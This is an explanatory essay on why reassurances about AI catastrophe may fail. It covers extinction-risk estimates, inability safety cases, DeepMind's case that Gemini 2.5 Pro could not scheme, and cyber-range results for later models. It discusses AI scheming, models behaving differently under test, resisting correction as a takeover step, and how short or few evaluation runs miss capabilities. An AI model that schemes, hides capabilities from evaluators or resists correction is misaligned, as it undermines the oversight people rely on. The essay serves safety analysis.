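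Such arguments can still justify a lower estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks that half the danger comes from AI seeking power and half from people misusing it. If this person halves the first part because AI lacks a drive for power, the total falls by a quarter. Someone who expects most power-seeking to come from pursuing tasks, rather than from such a drive, should reduce the estimate by less.

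### No comparison class

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection to assigning a probability to extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, calculating from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good record of personal judgment.

Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can combine these counts with theory to estimate how often large ones should happen. People have suggested comparing human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

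That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and forecasting experts tried to persuade one another about various risks. They gave these estimates for AI causing human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

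Few of them changed their minds. Their records on other questions cannot show who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, they would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

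They use this mainly against high estimates, and give reasons why forecasters probably overestimate the risk. For example, people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and then mix with others who agree.

But the objection weakens confident reassurance just as much. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million needs a comparison class or a trusted theory as much as someone who puts it at 10%. As with the Trinity test, our survival so far doesn't help justify the lower estimate, and there is no base rate to use if a reassuring argument turns out to be flawed.

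One sensible response is to favour measures worth taking across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience partly because it helps whatever the source of the danger. Vermeer suggests reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

### Survival stories

Another way to organise these arguments is to ask how humanity might survive. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with a two-premise argument for disaster: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and there are four ways that could happen:

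- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Each survival story is a claim that a precondition of the catastrophe will be missing. Zador and LeCun's argument supports the third, and Narayanan and Kapoor's mostly supports the fourth.

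The first story shows that such a claim can quickly lose its evidence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, written in 2025, cited signs that language models were improving more slowly than in 2022 and 2023 as a reason for reassurance. Models then improved a lot over the next year and a half. There may still be a barrier at some higher level, but the apparent slowdown was not evidence of one.

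Humanity needs only one of the stories to come true. If each has a 50% chance of failing, and they are independent, all four fail about 6% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of failing, the figure is 41%. But the stories are probably not independent. For example, intense competition between companies or countries would make a ban less likely and leave less time for oversight. In the extreme case where all four always fail together, a 50% chance of failure for each means a 50% chance of disaster.

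Arguments that the risk is high also depend on several conditions. In the version Swoboda and colleagues describe, people cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI, the AI adopts intermediate goals such as staying switched on, it improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, it resists correction, and people cannot outwit it. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%.

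Multiplying the five numbers can understate the risk, because some steps also have substitutes. For example, an AI could become extremely powerful through years of ordinary human research, without improving itself. The product estimates the chance of only one causal pathway, and the total risk includes the others.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

Much of this reassurance applies only to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues find that people on both sides of the debate use words such as "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. An argument that AI cannot kill everyone can then sound like an argument that it cannot kill millions.

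Catastrophes short of extinction have far fewer preconditions. For example, an AI would not have to aim at extinction, or keep running after people were gone, to help start a nuclear war. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's reply, the full RAND report takes seriously the possibility that an AI might deceive officials who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, or gain control of the weapons itself. The RAND team set these scenarios aside as extinction risks only because it expected some people to survive a nuclear winter.

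Lesser catastrophes also have better historical precedents. Pandemics, financial crises and major cyberattacks have all happened, some many times. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their May essay that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. AI may make such events more or less common, but analysts can start from past rates and adjust them.

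## AI developers' claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities

Companies that build AI models often justify releasing one by arguing that it could not cause severe harm even if someone tried to use it for that. This is an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. The argument concerns a particular model, so people can test it by giving the model a dangerous task under controlled conditions and seeing whether it succeeds.

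Developers can use a safety case to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an AI model as a list of capability "red lines", with evidence that the model has not crossed them.

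An inability argument has an advantage over most arguments from missing preconditions because the capability is a necessary condition for the harm. For example, a model that cannot break into a power company's network by any means will not break into one. The argument can still fail if developers check for the wrong capabilities, overlook one that the model has, or rely on the result for too long.

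### From a harm to a test score

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, helped to write a template for such arguments about hacking. According to AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses a capability evaluation to show that a model is safe is already making this argument implicitly. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, write it out in full. In outline:

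1. Define the harm, in this case an unacceptable increase in the risk from cyberattacks.
2. List the routes to it. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the software of a power grid.
3. Choose a task to stand in for each route. It might be a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters.
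4. Decide what score would be dangerous, by finding out how people with different levels of skill do on the same tasks.
5. Test the model. If it stays below the dangerous score on every task, conclude that it cannot cause the harm.

Suppose amateurs working alone solve 10% of the challenges and people with some training in cybersecurity solve 40%. If amateurs using the model solve 15%, the model has helped them a little but has not given them the ability of a trained person.

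Goemans and colleagues save work at the second step by concentrating on the easiest routes. They reason that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This is sensible as long as the same tasks are hard for models and people. But a model that can read a million lines of code in an afternoon might find a subtle flaw more easily than it could carry out a simple fraud.

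### How the argument can break

The developer's list of routes to catastrophe may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list from experience, and novel ones, which nobody can list, and therefore test for, in advance. They propose that the developer watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. But they admit that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has released its model for download can't withdraw the copies.

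For novel attacks, the template offers a plan for responding to them rather than evidence that the model is incapable of them. Even the list of conventional attacks may have gaps, because governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues also left to later research the large subject of attacks that an AI carries out by itself rather than by helping a person. In 2024 they called that ability "speculative".

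The tasks may also be poor stand-ins for real attacks. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tests the model will fail. If testers score finding flaws separately from exploiting them, they may miss what the model can do by combining the two.

The results also depend on how hard the testers tried. The same model can do much better with a web browser, software that lets it work through a long series of steps, or extra training on examples of the task. An attacker with a private collection of software flaws might train it better than the testers could. A model might also behave differently in tests than in use.

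Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by running too few trials. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, it will fail ten trials in a row 60% of the time, and the testers may then report that it cannot do the task. An attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities instead. Suppose each of four conditions has a 90% chance of holding: the list of routes is complete enough, the tasks are realistic, the score that counts as dangerous is set correctly, and the testing was thorough. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 66%.

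If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous when the argument fails, and no chance when it holds, the formula from Ord and colleagues gives an overall chance of about 7%. Testing would then have cut the risk by almost two thirds, but a developer could not call the remaining risk negligible.

### Results close to the threshold

The institute that helped write the template considered the argument good enough for systems with low capabilities, but wrote that "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease" as results approach the score considered dangerous. Near that score, small doubts about the tests and about where to set the threshold start to matter.

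Suppose testers estimate that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50%, but the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 35% and 65%. A model that scores 15% is safely below that range, but one that scores 45% has a one in three chance of being above the true threshold, even though it also passes the test.

The margin below a dangerous score also has to allow for improvement in the next model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compares two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%), and the later GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). If the dangerous score had been 30%, the older model would have reached only half of it, and the newer one would have exceeded it by 8 points.

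For models that have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them, the institute expected developers to argue instead that safeguards prevent misuse. Those arguments usually still include some claims about what the model cannot do. For example, the developer has to show that the model could not deliberately get around the safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

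In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case about scheming, in which a model deceives people in order to pursue hidden aims. The case concerned a model called Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise it. Its reasoning was roughly this:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in.
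2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If the first premise is true, the testers could be wrong about stealth and the conclusion would still hold, provided they were right about situational awareness. But the first premise resembles the Israeli belief that Egypt needed bombers before it could go to war. The premise may correctly describe one way of causing harm and leave out others.

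Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through ordinary controls, and an AI with the same access could make such a change.

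These examples weaken the premise without refuting it. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's claim was about a model with hidden aims. A saboteur needs some stealth to get a harmful change past people who might recognise it, though the CrowdStrike failure suggests that the saboteur may not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues chose as one measure of severe harm.

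According to the review, DeepMind gave little support for the premise beyond a short comparison with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually stopped from sabotaging or taking over a company. The reviewers reply that AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically check, and may all make the same mistake at once.

There was more evidence for the second premise. Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Most of the doubt is about whether doing badly on those tasks shows that the model lacks those abilities.

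The reviewers also could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming:

- It had not said how much damage counts as "severe harm".
- It had not said whether the model being assessed included tools and long-term memory.
- It covered use inside the company, but that could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It had not said what change in the model's behaviour would end the case's validity.

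The last omission is serious because companies want their products to have some of the missing abilities. An assistant that understands its own situation is more useful, so DeepMind's engineers would probably supply one of the missing preconditions as they improved the product.

Six reviewers spent about four months of combined work on DeepMind's safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, and they praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests. The reviewers applied the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which are much fairer if DeepMind used the case to decide on a release than if it wrote the case as research, but they could not establish which it had done.

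Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more broadly for depending too much on tests of the finished system. Engineers make an aircraft safe through careful decisions throughout its design, as well as by testing it once it is built. For AI, such decisions might include changing the training to limit what a model knows about weapons. This would strengthen an inability argument, because the developer would have a reason to expect the capability to be absent as well as a test that didn't find it.

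### Limits that later models passed

For several years, developers and testers have published reports on what AI models cannot do, so some of these reports can be checked against later models. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its first technical report on the Gemini models, that they could solve various entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.

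The UK institute tests longer attacks on simulated computer networks it calls cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and represents a small, poorly defended company. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower until a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten tries.

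OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability against levels it defined in advance. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the lower "High" level, but that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra.

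| Reported limit | Who reported it | What later models did |
|---|---|---|
| Struggled with long hacking challenges | Google, about its first Gemini models (2023) | Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones (April 2026) |
| Attacks by an AI acting alone were "speculative" | Goemans and colleagues, about AI in general (2024) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network without help (2026) |
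| No model had completed Cooling Tower | The UK institute, about every model it had tried | A newer Claude Mythos Preview completed it (2026) |
| Below "Critical" for hacking | OpenAI, about its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" (2026) |

Of these four claims, only OpenAI's was a developer's formal safety rating that the same developer's later models overtook. Google was describing test results, and a competitor's model later did well on long attacks. The Cooling Tower entry records who had passed a test. Still, each of the four would have been a poor basis for predicting what AI could do by the end of 2026.

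Models from more than one developer have passed these limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK institute's simulated attacks. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

All four entries are about hacking, so they are weak evidence of how long similar claims about biological weapons would last. The list also leaves out most of the limits that still hold, because repeated failures on a test are rarely reported.

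Two of the claims may have been correct about the particular models tested. Nobody in these accounts has shown that GPT-5.6 Sol belonged at the "Critical" level, and the UK institute's tests suggest that OpenAI was right. Reviewers also did not reject DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they thought the evidence for it was weak. But the tests of these models could not support a claim that later models would lack the same capabilities.

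### The hardest test network

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Zero Energy, a network the UK's AI Security Institute built after Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as its hardest cyber range so far, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute spent five months on it, with help from a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

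GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

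Three of the test conditions made the models look more dangerous than they would be in public use. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards was right, since an inability argument is about what a model can do without them. The other two conditions matter more, because a real company might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours in its network, and might not have made the same mistake. So the result is good evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, as the institute concluded, but it doesn't show how often these models would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

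A test can also easily miss a capability if it ends too soon. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so testers who stopped each run after 40 hours would have recorded at least six of them as failures. They might then have described the model as unreliable at a task that it completed every time it was allowed to finish.

Once a developer can no longer say that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to show that people cannot access that capability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors conversations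 and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, so the real chance could be much lower.

### How long people expected the limits to last

A developer that tests a model has to decide how soon to test again, which depends on how fast it expects AI to improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own, against what happened.

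| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
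| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about the first two. A company that had used his FrontierMath forecast to estimate when a model might reach 32% would have been at least a year late.

He argues that on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 5% on a test of a dangerous skill can therefore seem very far from a 40% threshold even though it is only three doublings away.

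These errors are less independent than they look, because they mostly come from underestimating the same trend. Todd says his forecasts improved once he noticed this. Given these errors, someone who said in 2024 or 2025 that a capability was years away needed a better reason than expert opinion. But the record does not show that AI will always arrive early, because the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

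### When an inability argument is sound

The most defensible claims are narrow. It is easier to defend "this model, with these tools and up to 100 hours for each attempt, cannot break into a well-defended network without help, and we will test it again in three months" than "AI cannot break into well-defended networks". The narrower claim specifies a model, a harm and a period, so other people can check it and will know when it has expired.

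A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability does fairly well on the six tests for reliable reassurance. Lacking the ability blocks every route to harm that depends on it, and testers can measure the ability directly. The claim is weaker when a developer extends it to harms that don't require the ability, as DeepMind may have done with stealth. The main substitutes for the ability are better tools, further training, or a person who supplies the missing skill. Developers need to retest even models they haven't changed, because all of these can appear later.

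How long the claim lasts depends on who controls the model. A developer that has published its model for download needs a wider safety margin from the start than one that runs it on its own computers, because it cannot withdraw the model if a new test goes badly. As with the Russian field hospitals in January 2022, the claim's reliability also depends on how quickly somebody could supply what is missing, which the developer is usually working to do.

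New models need their own tests. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold, and a company releases four a year. If it tests only once a year, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four has crossed the threshold, possibly months before anyone checks. Anyone confident that later models will stay below the threshold would need another reason, such as evidence of a technical barrier or a decision not to build models that would cross it.

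The claim must also be modest. Goemans and colleagues described acceptable risk in words because they thought nobody could yet quantify it reliably. Good tests, a wide margin and a short period can justify calling a severe harm from one model unlikely, but not a figure like one in a million, because the chance that the tests missed something is far larger than that.
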